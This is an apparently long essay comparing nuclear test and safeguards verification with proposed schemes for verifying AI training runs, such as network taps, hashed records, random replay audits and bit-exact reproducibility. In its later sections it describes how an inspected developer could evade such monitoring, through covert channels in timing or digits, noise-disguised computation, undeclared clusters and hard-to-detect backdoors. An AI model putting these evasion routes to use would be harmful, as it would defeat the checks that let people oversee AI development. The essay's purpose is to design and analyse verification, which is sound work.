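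The Data Centre grades each sample from 1 to 5. Level 5 means the filter may hold several of the radionuclides that a nuclear explosion produces. A Level 5 filter automatically goes to two of the 16 supporting laboratories, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. Nizamska, Rozmaric and Villarreal explain that the station splits the filter, with one half going to the nearest laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random. The nearest laboratory can presumably start sooner, but it may belong to the host state or a close ally. The random choice makes it harder for a host to arrange a false result in advance.

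Rozmaric and colleagues count only 176 Level 5 particulate samples between January 2006 and July 2025, or about nine a year. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of IMS radionuclide station and laboratory measurements* that the CTBTO sent three filters from its station at Ussuriysk, in Russia's Far East, to selected laboratories after North Korea announced a nuclear test on 3 September 2017.

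The laboratories can correct errors in the first measurement. *Evaluating Cs-137 Analytical Variations in IMS Network Particulate Samples* (Villarreal, Rozmaric and colleagues) compared ten years of results for caesium-137, a long-lived product of nuclear fission. The Data Centre's values were typically 63% higher than the laboratories', and false-positive rates reached 86% at some stations. The paper adds that a laboratory can always confirm caesium-137 in an unsplit filter. Splitting leaves each laboratory with less material, and a single radioactive particle can end up in only one half.

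Radioactive decay also weakens the evidence during transit. Barium-140, another fission product, has a half-life of about 12.8 days, so a ten-day trip would leave 58% of it. *Constraints from Transport Times and Minimum Detectable Activity* (Buhmann, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2017) examines how such delays limit what the laboratories can find in weak samples.

A host that wanted to hide a test could have its operator swap the filter before shipping it, but the Data Centre would already have the original filter's spectrum, and the substitute would have to match it. The host would do better to cheat earlier, for instance by feeding clean air to the pump. Monitors on the air flow and the filter's position make this harder, and stations in other countries might still detect the plume from the test. Like the Data Centre, a replay facility would depend on material that the inspected party had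 handled first. A commitment to the training record would limit what the party could substitute later, as the early spectrum does for the filter.

### Highly enriched uranium at Natanz

In 2003 the IAEA found uranium particles in Iran and spent more than two years working out where they had come from. Between March and June, inspectors took baseline samples at Natanz, where Iran was building a pilot enrichment plant, before the first uranium gas went into the centrifuges. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium and that no nuclear material had entered the plant. On 11 June the agency gave Iran results showing particles of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

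Iranian officials said in August that imported centrifuge parts must have been contaminated before they reached Iran. They did not claim that the laboratory had made a mistake or that inspectors had brought the particles with them. If the parts were contaminated abroad, the particles could have been present at the site without being evidence of enrichment in Iran. The particles could also have come from uranium that Iran had enriched itself, as the United States alleged, or imported secretly. A State Department official told Arms Control Today that Iran might have tested centrifuges with uranium gas bought from China in 1991.

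Further swipes narrowed the possibilities but did not settle the matter. They showed two types of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, and differences between the casings of individual centrifuges. In August Iran finally allowed sampling at the Kalaye workshop, where inspectors noticed considerable modifications since their visit in March. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the work might affect the accuracy of the sampling, but the swipes still detected both low and highly enriched uranium. The agency discussed these results with Iran on 16 September, about five weeks after taking the samples (IAEA, November 2003).

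If contamination from imported parts explained the particles found at the sites, those particles should have resembled the ones on the parts, which the IAEA could test. By September 2004, most of the highly enriched uranium at Natanz and Kalaye correlated reasonably well with what was on the parts. However, the IAEA's report under the same title (2004) listed several findings that this explanation did not account for. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium, while the imported ones carried both low and highly enriched uranium. Particles enriched to 36% appeared mainly at three of the places that had held imported parts, and were unusually common at Kalaye.

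To go further, the agency needed material from the supplier. Inspectors took samples at several locations in Pakistan, but President Musharraf said in March 2005 that his government had not yet decided whether to let them sample old centrifuge parts (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*, 2005). The parts arrived in Vienna on 21 May. The IAEA's reports identify their source only as "another Member State", but an agency spokesman confirmed that they came from Pakistan (Arms Control Wonk, *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples*, 2005). Goldschmidt (2005), then the agency's head of safeguards, expected the analysis to take about two months, and the Seibersdorf laboratory finished it in early August.

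The IAEA wrote in its 2005 report on Iran that the results "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. An anonymous diplomat was less cautious in the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005), saying the tests had "concluded" that the traces came from imported equipment. The IAEA's wording seems the better guide, because Pakistan chose which parts to send for comparison, and the agency could not be sure that they were typical of what the smugglers had sold to Iran. Pakistan had also told the agency that some of Iran's parts might have come from elsewhere.

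Iran's explanation of the highly enriched uranium was therefore probably mostly right, but its wider account was false. By November 2004 the IAEA had established that Iran tested centrifuges at Kalaye with imported natural uranium in 1999 and 2002 without reporting it. The State Department official had been right to suspect secret tests, although tests on that scale with natural uranium would not explain the highly enriched particles. In early 2006 the agency was still investigating the low enriched uranium and some of the highly enriched particles (IAEA (2006)).

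In a related case, records were more useful than further swipes. Inspectors had found highly enriched particles on spent-fuel containers at a waste store in Karaj, and Iran blamed leaking fuel from its research reactor. It supplied a report on the leaks and figures for the uranium mass and burnup (how much of the fuel the reactor has consumed) of all the fuel assemblies. The stated burnup matched what the IAEA calculated for most of the particles, and the agency closed the question (IAEA, 2007). A smaller finding, of particles on equipment at a technical university in Tehran, was still open in November 2007. A former head of Iran's Physics Research Centre had bought the equipment, and the agency was waiting for answers about what it was meant for and where the particles had come from (IAEA, 2007).

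### Codes, copies and spares for replay

A replay facility could easily imitate the coding of nuclear samples by replacing the developer's name on a segment with a number, so that technicians would not know whose run they were checking. This would work well if software did the whole comparison, but badly with a human assessor, because source code contains many clues to its origin, such as file names, comments and the engineering team's habits. The verifying party would also usually know which side had brought the disk, so coding would mainly be useful with third-country laboratories or staff.

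Replicates are easier to make for replay than for uranium samples. Two halves of an air filter can differ, but two copies of a file are identical, which anyone can check against the hash. Two clusters could therefore replay exactly the same segment. However, ten copies of a segment still provide only one observation of a training run, whereas wiping ten surfaces with separate cloths provides ten observations of a building. To learn more about the run, the verifying party has to draw more segments.

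A stored spare would also last better. Barium decays in transit and bulk analysis consumes the cloth, but a disk can outlast many replays if someone maintains it. But the spare would contain the model's weights. The inspected party could keep the disk while the verifying party kept only the hashes, which would reveal any substitution. This would fail if the inspected party claimed to have lost the disk after a disputed result, so the treaty would have to count a missing record as a failed check. Sealing an encrypted copy at the facility and giving the inspected party the key would protect the weights better, but the treaty would then have to count a lost key as a failed check too.

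Training runs that start from another developer's model are a fairly direct parallel to the Iranian case. Replay can confirm what the inspected party did to the weights after obtaining them, but not who made them or with how much computation. If the original developer has published the weights, comparing hashes would establish where they came from. If not, the verifying party would need the cooperation of a foreign company, much as the IAEA needed Pakistan's, and the company might have reasons to refuse. Requiring every run to start from a known seed would avoid the problem, but would also prohibit a common and often harmless way of building models.

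Nuclear samples and AI training records differ most in who produces the evidence. At Natanz, an international inspector chose the surface and wiped it, and the dust was there whether Iran wanted it or not. A training record is written by the inspected party, which decides what to log, and a random draw can select only from the logged segments. Sealed disks and careful couriers would preserve the record from the moment of handover, but showing that the data centre's accelerators had carried out the recorded computation would require an independent way to tie the record to the machines.

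## How data are authenticated, from monitoring stations to training records

The CTBTO depends on evidence from the states it may incriminate, since they run the stations on their own territory. In *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*, the CTBTO describes a 13-year project it carried out in Russia with the defence ministry's Special Monitoring Service. If Russia secretly tested a weapon, the same ministry might be involved with both the test and the instruments that recorded it.

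The organisation tries to make interference detectable at each step between the sensor and the governments that use the data, because it cannot post its own guards at roughly 300 stations. A training record needs similar protection, because the inspected party's own machines write it.

### From the sensor to the governments

The first protection is at the sensor. Coyne and colleagues explain that seismic and infrasound stations report whether the equipment vault is open and whether the clock agrees with universal time. The clock matters because analysts locate an event from the times at which its waves reach different stations, so an error of a few seconds in one clock could shift the estimated position by tens of kilometres. Seismic stations also report whether a calibration signal is running, so that nobody mistakes a test signal for a real one.

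Equipment at the station then signs the data with a private key, which stays at the station. The digital signature is a short code that fits only that data. Anyone with the linked public key can check the signature but cannot produce a valid one. This suits rival states because, with a single shared key, every state that could check Russian data could also forge it, and Russia could dismiss an embarrassing recording as an American forgery.

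Most seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations send data continuously, in frames of up to 10 or 30 seconds depending on the sensor. In the newer of two formats, the equipment signs each sensor's data separately and then signs the whole frame. Each frame also has a sequence number, so a missing frame leaves a gap in the numbering.

The private key sits in a tamper-resistant device that reports any attempt to interfere with it. The CTBTO issues and maintains the keys, so every government has to trust it to say which public key belongs to which station. A dishonest official who registered a false key might pass off invented data as a station's. The host state could dispute the forgery by producing its own copy of the recording, but other governments would have to decide whom to believe.

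Data from most stations travel by satellite to a ground station and then over a land connection to Vienna. Some countries first collect the data from several stations in one place and then send them on. Stations that transmit continuously must deliver at least 98% of the expected data, and 97% within five minutes of recording, which leaves a forger little time. Radionuclide stations email one particle spectrum a day and may take up to three days to report a sample. They also report on their own condition every two to six hours, so staff in Vienna should quickly notice if one stops transmitting.

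When data arrive, the International Data Centre can use the public key to confirm that the station's private key signed them and that nobody has changed them since. It stores them in a database and supplies the raw data to any signatory that wants them. If the signatures are sent with the data, a National Data Centre can repeat the check itself instead of relying on the one done in Vienna. Signatures also protect commands sent to the stations. When the International Data Centre orders a station to calibrate a seismometer, the station's equipment checks that the order is authentic before carrying it out.

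### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the station's key signed the data and that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that the sensor was measuring what it should. If a host fed clean air to a radionuclide station's pump, the equipment would record an accurate spectrum of that air, and the signature would still be valid.

A signature also cannot show that the station has sent everything it recorded. Sequence numbers reveal that frames are missing, but a gap looks the same whether a storm broke the antenna or an operator unplugged the equipment. Seismic and infrasound stations must be able to store at least seven days of data, so the network can catch up after an accidental fault. After an outage, the stations send the newest data first and fill in the older data as capacity allows. The late data still have valid signatures, but these would not reveal whether the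 operator had disturbed the sensor during the interruption.

### The Russian stations that stopped sending in August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site on the White Sea killed at least five people. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, said only that the accident involved "isotopic power sources". In *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, Webb (2019) reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, thought Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August.

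The monitoring system detected the accident even though it was not a nuclear test. One seismic and three infrasound stations recorded the blast, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. NORSAR's *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia*, a statement by a Norwegian monitoring institute, adds that the seismic signal meant the explosion happened on the ground or in contact with it, for example on water.

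The CTBTO could not identify the radioactive material from waves, so it needed data from its radionuclide stations, seven of which are in Russia. It modelled the path of a possible plume, which would have reached Dubna around midday on 10 August, Kirov a day later and Zalesovo on 13 August. The Independent reported that Dubna and Kirov, the two stations nearest the explosion, stopped transmitting on 10 August. By 13 August, only two of the seven Russian stations were sending data.

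Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Lassina Zerbo, then the organisation's head, announced that the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending their backlog of data. He also praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). On the same day Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO had no mandate over weapons development. He had a legal point, because the treaty was not in force, but it was an odd point to make if the network had simply failed.

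*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) cites a calculation by the Middlebury scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently fall silent within days of each other. The calculation is a good argument against coincidence, but it does not rule out a shared fault. If Russia collected the data from several stations at one place before sending them to Vienna, a single breakdown there could have silenced them all. A shared fault is less plausible, though, because the stations did not all stop together, and the first two to stop were the ones the plume would have reached first. Deliberate interruption therefore seems more likely, and experts cited in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) said the failures had not happened by chance.

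Jeffrey Lewis, also of the Middlebury Institute, argued that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data (Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019)). This was true of the blast but less so of the radioactive material. In the CTBTO's model, the plume seems to have first reached a station outside Russia on 18 August, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. NORSAR detected no extra radioactivity on Spitsbergen, but its station there was upwind.

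Other findings from abroad were ambiguous. Norway's nuclear safety authority found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border and could not say whether they came from the accident, according to Newshub's *Russian rocket explosion was actually two blasts* (2019). NORSAR's chief executive told Reuters that the institute had registered a second explosion, but the institute said in a statement that the second signal might have come from a mine in Finland.

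Some of the isotopes involved also decay almost completely within ten days. Russia's weather service later reported strontium-91, which has a half-life of about 9.7 hours, in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, along with barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. About 2% of the strontium-91 would have been left when the plume was due at Dubna, 54 hours after the explosion, and less than a ten-millionth when it was due in Mongolia. The reported isotopes confirmed that nuclear fission had taken place but, in Pollack's view, revealed little else about the engine. If Russia wanted to protect the design, cutting off the nearest stations for a few days was probably a sensible way to do it.

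The CTBTO's technical requirements allow a radionuclide station to be down for at most seven days in a row and 15 days in a year. By 20 August, the Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov had apparently sent no data for ten days. The organisation could cite the limit but had no means of making Russia meet it.

An agreement on AI training would need a much shorter limit. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and each sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. In seven unobserved days it could perform

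$$10^5 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 604{,}800 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, which is more than the size of training run that Shavit's inspection estimate was meant to catch. A silence of several hours would therefore have to count as a serious event, and the parties would need to agree in advance on what an innocent failure looks like.

### Network taps on a training cluster

Since no foreign station can detect a training run, an independent record of a cluster's activity has to come from equipment inside or next to it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes taking this record from the cluster's network traffic. The paper describes a design rather than a working system, and Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in it.

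The inspected party would first divide its accelerators into units and close every route in or out of each unit except certain cables. An IMS station has an alarm on its vault door, whereas the cluster would have continuous monitoring of the people who enter and the equipment they touch, sensors for suspicious radio or sound emissions, and random hardware inspections. Cankaya considers all this necessary because seals and tamper-resistant chips alone are unlikely to withstand a determined state.

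On each remaining cable, a splitter made of fused glass fibres would copy the passing light to a network tap. The tap is a simple device, ideally without software, that hashes groups of data packets without interpreting their contents. It would send out only the hashes, which serve as commitments to the traffic and are the equivalent of the signatures that an IMS station sends with its data.

Both sides would receive and store the hashes. The inspected party would also keep the traffic itself, or be able to reproduce it exactly, and write a manifest listing which hashes belong to which files or computations. The manifest might label one range of hashes as a file download and another as a model's answer to a user. The verifying party can test the manifest by choosing hashes at random, at any later time, and demanding the data behind them. The inspected party would then enter that data into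 an isolated system, where computers would check it against the hashes and the manifest and replay the computation.

When an inspected party commits to a record it wrote itself, the commitment covers only what that party chooses to present. A network tap would partly solve this problem, because the commitment would then cover the traffic that the machines actually sent and received.

The CTBTO relies on a protected device to guard the private key and on its own staff to manage the keys. Cankaya argues that rivals cannot rely on a shared chip in this way. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but Cankaya says they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya's proposal therefore lets each side check the devices it distrusts.

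The verifying party supplies the tap, and the inspected party worries that it might leak secrets. A second glass splitter therefore gives the inspected party a copy of everything the tap sends. The inspected party recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its pulses or the properties of the light, so the inspected party's equipment retransmits the signal in batches or at random intervals. Because the inspected party could alter the hashes at this stage, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the tap's side for comparison. The only parts that both sides must trust are glass, lenses and other components that cannot compute, and either side can take these to a laboratory for inspection.

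IMS stations timestamp their data and report the state of their clocks. A tap would send no timestamps, because the last digits of a very precise one could carry a hidden message. Each party would instead record when the hashes arrived.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. The tap would sit on the connections between the whole data centre and the outside world. It would hash the contents of packets, replace the parts of their headers that could carry hidden information with random numbers that both parties help to generate, and even out the packets' timing. These measures are meant to stop the inspected party from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. They do not directly stop the work itself, so results could stay inside the data centre until someone found another way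 to remove them.

The two systems also differ in who holds the evidence. After a station has sent its data, the CTBTO in Vienna and many governments may hold copies that the host cannot take back. Under Cankaya's proposal, the inspected party has the only readable copy. If it deleted an incriminating record, it would fail the check when the verifying party asked for the data. The CTBTO had no equivalent rule when the Russian stations stopped sending data. A tap that stopped sending would also leave a visible gap, although Cankaya has not settled how to keep hashes from being dropped on the way to the verifying party.

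Another advantage of stored records is that the verifying party could examine them again years later with better software. To cheat, an inspected party would have to produce records that pass future tests as well as current ones.

### Where the proposal is weakest for training

Cankaya's detailed example follows a user's request to a finished model, which is an easier case than training. A model answering requests might run on a few hundred accelerators that exchange most of their data among themselves, so the tap would only need to capture the text and files going in and out. In a large training run, the whole cluster works on one model, and the accelerators continually exchange changes to its weights.

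One solution is to draw the boundary around the entire cluster. The tap would then record the training data and code going in, and perhaps the finished weights coming out. But if the saved states stayed inside, no hash from the tap would cover them, and the verifying party would have no independent commitment to the start and end of each segment. Requiring the developer to send every saved state across a monitored cable might fix this, but it would add a great deal of traffic.

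The alternative is to tap the internal networks that connect the accelerators to each other and to storage. These carry far more data than the outside connections. Cankaya expects taps there would have to capture random portions of the optical signal rather than all of it. Engineers are still studying whether this is practical at the speeds of these networks.

Memory challenges could supplement the taps. A device controlled by the verifying party would request a random part of the data a machine is supposed to hold and time the answer. Reading the data from local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching it from another server takes roughly one to two microseconds. A fast, correct answer could therefore show that particular weights were on a particular machine at a particular moment, much like the hashes that Shavit wanted chips to record. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody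 has demonstrated over a network that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

A hash from a tap proves which data crossed the cable, just as a station's signature proves which data the key signed, but it does not prove that the declared computation produced them. Replay can test that, but only for traffic it can reproduce. Much of what enters and leaves a data centre has nothing to do with training, for example maintenance sessions and messages that schedule jobs. Some of it, such as temperature readings, cannot be recomputed and could in principle hide information. The parties would have to limit such traffic by rule. The scheme's strength depends heavily on how much of the outgoing traffic a data centre could realistically account for, a question Cankaya puts to readers.

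### How many records to check

The earlier example, in which 60 random draws probably caught a developer who had falsified 5% of the segments, is one case of a general formula. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the committed items is false. A single random check misses the false items with probability $1 - p$. If the verifying party makes $n$ independent checks, all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the probability of catching at least one false item is

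$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the items are false, 300 checks have a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.1% are false, the same 300 checks have only about a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes 3,000. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires about $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of items that are false. Because the total number of items does not matter, Cankaya thinks sampling could work even for very large data centres.

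The chance of detection, though, depends on how the cheating is spread. Suppose a developer uses a declared cluster for forbidden work on one day in a hundred and gives a false account of everything the cluster did that day. About 1% of the record is then false, and 300 random checks will probably find some of it. Dividing the record into shorter segments leaves this share unchanged, and each replay takes less computation. But 3,000 checks would still miss a single false segment in 10,000 about 74% of the time, so sampling is poor at detecting a small but important change, such as a brief stage of training on prohibited data.

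The formula assumes that the verifying party chooses items at random after the inspected party has committed to all of them, and that the inspected party can neither predict nor influence the choice. It also assumes that a check always detects a false item. If a check detects one only with probability $q$, $pq$ replaces $p$ in the formula. With 1% of the items false and checks that detect half of them, 300 checks find at least one false item with probability $1 - 0.995^{300}$, or about 78%. $q$ depends partly on the tolerance, because a loose tolerance lets some false segments pass.

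Honest errors also become likely over many checks. If one honest item in a thousand fails because of a hardware fault or a software bug, 3,000 checks of a truthful record will produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. Cankaya worries that a cheater could then blame malfunctions for its failures, or that the verifying party could treat every malfunction as a violation and wreck the agreement. Without knowing how often honest items fail, the verifying party can infer very little from a single failure among thousands of checks. Extensive testing before the system enters service would show that rate and what causes the failures.

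Small audits can also add up over time. Ten audits of 300 items each are as likely to catch a false item as one audit of 3,000, if the share of false items stays the same. Cankaya assumes that a state that has joined an agreement will want to keep its cheating secret, so it has to escape every audit, and this may deter it even if each audit is fairly weak. Repeated audits work better against a long-running violation than against a single training run, because with monthly audits the developer might finish the forbidden model and use it before any audit found a false segment.

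Checking more samples would not detect training on undeclared machines. The verifying party draws its sample from hashes that the taps have sent, and a cluster without a tap sends none. A state could run all its declared clusters honestly and train a forbidden model in a secret one, leaving no false items for the checks to find. Cankaya and Kryś's team explicitly exclude undeclared hardware from their work. To find hidden accelerators, states would need other methods, such as the ownership records that Shavit proposed or their own intelligence services.

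## When two laboratories must agree: quality control, tolerances and matching hardware

An examination can go wrong even if the cloth reaches the laboratory in an unbroken bag or the file matches its hash. So the analogy also depends on whether different laboratories, or different clusters, get comparable results.

A measurement is repeatable if a laboratory measures one sample twice and gets the same number, and reproducible if another laboratory, with its own staff and instruments, also gets that number. The number may still be wrong. A balance that reads 2% too high will do so every time, and two laboratories whose balances have the same fault will agree.

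### Quality control in the nuclear laboratories

A laboratory has to qualify before the IAEA sends it samples. Qualification typically takes two to five years, according to Balsley, Humphrey and Baude's *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories* (2024). SRNL has belonged to the network since February 2016. By March 2023 it had qualified for two of the network's five kinds of work, nuclear material analysis and the supply of reference materials. Its methods for measuring the amount of uranium and plutonium in a sample are also accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories.

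A reference material is one whose composition specialists have already carefully established. The laboratory measures it like any other sample, and a consistent gap from the certified value reveals an error that repeating the measurement would not. *Certification of Uranium Isotope Amount Ratios* describes three such materials made from uranium ore concentrate, which analysts measured with six kinds of mass spectrometry. For one of them, the certified ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 0.0072563 ± 0.0000010.

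Laboratories that analyse single particles need reference materials in the form of particles. SRNL makes grains about a micrometre across containing known quantities of uranium and plutonium, and its programme is one of only three that the IAEA has qualified for this. A mistake by one of these producers could bias the results of many laboratories in the same direction, so they would still agree with each other.

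Analysts may take unusual care when they know they are measuring a reference material. The IAEA mixes blind test samples in with the real ones, which shows how a laboratory normally performs. It also sends each environmental sample to at least two laboratories, so it routinely compares their results. But nobody knows the right answer for a real sample, so agreement shows only that the result is reproducible.

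The CTBTO uses a similar principle in proficiency tests for its radionuclide laboratories, giving them a common sample and comparing their results. The Data Centre's caesium-137 values were inflated, and remeasuring the filters at the station would probably have given the same excess, which is why an outside comparison is necessary.

### How large a difference is normal

Two honest laboratories rarely report exactly the same ratio for the same sample, so the parties need to know in advance how large a difference to expect. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists expected uncertainties by method and material. Each entry separates random error, which changes from one measurement to the next, from systematic error, which stays the same. The values are targets without legal force, and they describe what an ordinary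 laboratory at a nuclear facility should achieve under normal conditions.

The IAEA first issued target values in 1993, following a European list from 1979. The values are based largely on pairs of measurements that the agency has kept for more than 30 years, one declared by the state and one made by inspectors on the same material. The agency's statisticians use the differences to estimate the two kinds of error. Experts from facilities, laboratories and inspectorates then agree on the final values, so a state would find it awkward to reject a tolerance that its own specialists had helped to set. According to *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024), the network now has more than 100 experts, who can update a value whenever necessary instead of waiting about ten years for a new edition.

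To see how such values are used, suppose laboratory A reports a ratio of 0.007257 for a sample and laboratory B reports 0.007246. Each result $r$ has a standard uncertainty $u$, which describes its typical error. If the errors are independent, a common test accepts the two results as consistent when

$$|r_A - r_B| \le 2\sqrt{u_A^2 + u_B^2}$$

Results from honest laboratories fail this test about 5% of the time. Here the difference is 0.000011, or 0.15% of the ratio. If each laboratory has an uncertainty of 0.1%, the limit on the right-hand side is about 0.000021, so the difference is within the normal range. If each has an uncertainty of 0.02%, the limit falls to about 0.000004 and someone has to explain the difference.

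The IAEA cannot tell from the two reports alone which laboratory is wrong. But if the sample was a blind portion of the certified uranium, the agency would know that A was within 0.01% of the certified value and B was about 0.14% below it.

An error of this size would not matter for checking only whether a state's uranium was natural, as declared, but it could matter in accounting for a large stock. If a plant handled four tonnes of uranium-235 a year, and its measurements had random and systematic errors of 0.1% each, averaging 100 measurements would reduce the random error to 0.01%, or 0.4 kg. The systematic error would remain 0.1%, or 4 kg, however many samples the laboratory measured.

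### Why an honest replay can differ

Similar distinctions apply to computers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Gensyn, calls a computation deterministic if the same machine returns the same result every time. It calls the computation reproducible only if different kinds of hardware also return that result, down to the last bit. Most machine-learning software can be set to run deterministically, but this does not guarantee reproducibility.

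Different hardware can give different results for the same calculation because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0. An accelerator splits long sums into many parts, and the order in which it combines them depends on the chip, software version and settings. Another short calculation in *Hawkeye* gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S accelerator and 0.0020 on its A100.

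The exact answer to that calculation is 0.002, so the A100 is right. But if a developer trained on L40S chips, a faithful replay has to return 0. Nuclear laboratories try to get as close as possible to the true composition of a sample, whereas a replay facility has to repeat the original machine's rounding errors, so using a more accurate computer could make an honest developer fail. Small differences can also grow during training, because each update starts from the result of the last.

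### Accepting a tolerance

The simplest remedy is to set a tolerance that allows for the noise. The facility could replay many honest segments on different hardware and record how much the results differ, which is similar to how the IAEA sets its target values. It could collect these paired results far faster than the IAEA collected its own. But a developer might choose unusually noisy settings to get a wider tolerance, so the parties might have to ban some settings. Shorter segments would permit a tighter tolerance, but the developer would have to save the model's state more often.

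*DiFR* (2025) applies statistical tests of this kind to inference, the running of a finished model. One version checks the tokens, or pieces of text, the model produced. It reliably detects wrongly configured models from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, though the result applies to the whole batch and not to any one text in it. Another version checks the model's internal values and can detect small changes in numerical precision from a single token.

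A tolerance leaves some room for cheating. In principle, an inspected party could hide messages in digits that nobody can verify, or disguise extra computation as rounding noise. Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it is safe to ignore small discrepancies that a dishonest party may be producing on purpose. Donaghy and colleagues worry about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a developer can plant with only a few training examples and that an approximate check might miss.

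How tight the tolerance must be depends on what the treaty restricts. If it limits the size of training runs, a moderately loose tolerance may be enough, because leaving out a large share of the updates should change the weights by far more than rounding does. If it bans particular training data, training on a few forbidden documents might change the weights by less than the tolerance and so go undetected.

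### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent noise in inference is predictable. The verifying party can reproduce a result exactly if the inspected party records five details:

1. the model of chip;
2. the exact weights, in the numerical format in use;
3. the parallel layout, meaning how the work is divided among accelerators;
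4. the software versions and any custom code;
5. the batch size, meaning how many inputs the chip processes together at each step.

Only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, and logging it takes one number per step. Cankaya tested this with two common inference programs on rented NVIDIA accelerators, without turning on any determinism setting. With the details fixed, results were identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same model in different companies' data centres. Moving between two older versions of NVIDIA's software changed some internal values by 1% to 5%, but a more recent minor update changed nothing.

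The one real source of randomness was code that adds partial results in whatever order they finish, so even the same chip can give different answers. Cankaya found that a few models with compressed integer weights ran on such code, and switching to different code fixed the problem in one of them.

Cankaya also claims that the verifying party does not need identical hardware, because an emulator running on ordinary processors can imitate every rounding step of the accelerator. Cankaya built one for Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. For one of the model's two main types of layer, the emulator exactly matched four NVIDIA accelerators, the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. For the other, more complicated type, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test on 4,000 tokens. *Hawkeye* independently supports part of Cankaya's claim, having reproduced matrix multiplications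 from three generations of NVIDIA chips on a CPU without error.

Exact replay could also reveal false statements about how a computation was done. Rounding errors depend on the chip and the software, so they can help identify which were used, and a developer who secretly processed extra inputs might also leave a trace in the results. But in Cankaya's tests, some batch sizes gave identical results, and when the model read inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size often made no difference.

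None of these experiments replayed the training of a frontier model. Training also has a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and a step in which the accelerators add up their contributions. Both can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that frontier developers already use deterministic alternatives, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which claims that its own add little overhead. Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover either step, and it emulates only NVIDIA chips.

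Gensyn has gone further with training, but on a small scale. Its OPEN-1B model has 1.6 billion parameters and took about a month to train on 48 H100 accelerators. The software fixes the order of every sum, calculates random numbers from a seed and a position, and keeps the data in the same order however many machines are used. Donaghy and colleagues say anyone can replay any step exactly on an NVIDIA or Apple chip or an ordinary processor. This is the developer's own account, and the arithmetic library is proprietary, so rival states would want to inspect it before relying on it.

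Gensyn's training ran at about a fifth of the speed of well-optimised conventional software. To avoid an even greater slowdown, Gensyn used 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic, and the model's training loss slowly drifted away from that of a conventional comparison run. In the working paper on network taps, Cankaya expects verification to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, limits that a fivefold slowdown would far exceed.

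Integer arithmetic could solve the problem more directly, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs from a language model on two different families of processor. But this result also covers inference rather than training, and the method works only if the developer has agreed to run the model in integer arithmetic from the start.

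Exact replay also makes disputes easier to narrow down. *Verde* (2025) combines Gensyn's library with a referee who decides between parties that report different results. Suppose two clusters replay 1,024 updates and hash the weights after each one. If their final hashes differ, they can compare the hashes halfway through, then halfway through the half containing the first difference, and so on. Ten comparisons find the update where the weights first differed. This would be much harder if the results only had to match within a tolerance, because the two sets of weights might differ slightly from the first update onwards.

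### Matching chips, emulators or a tolerance

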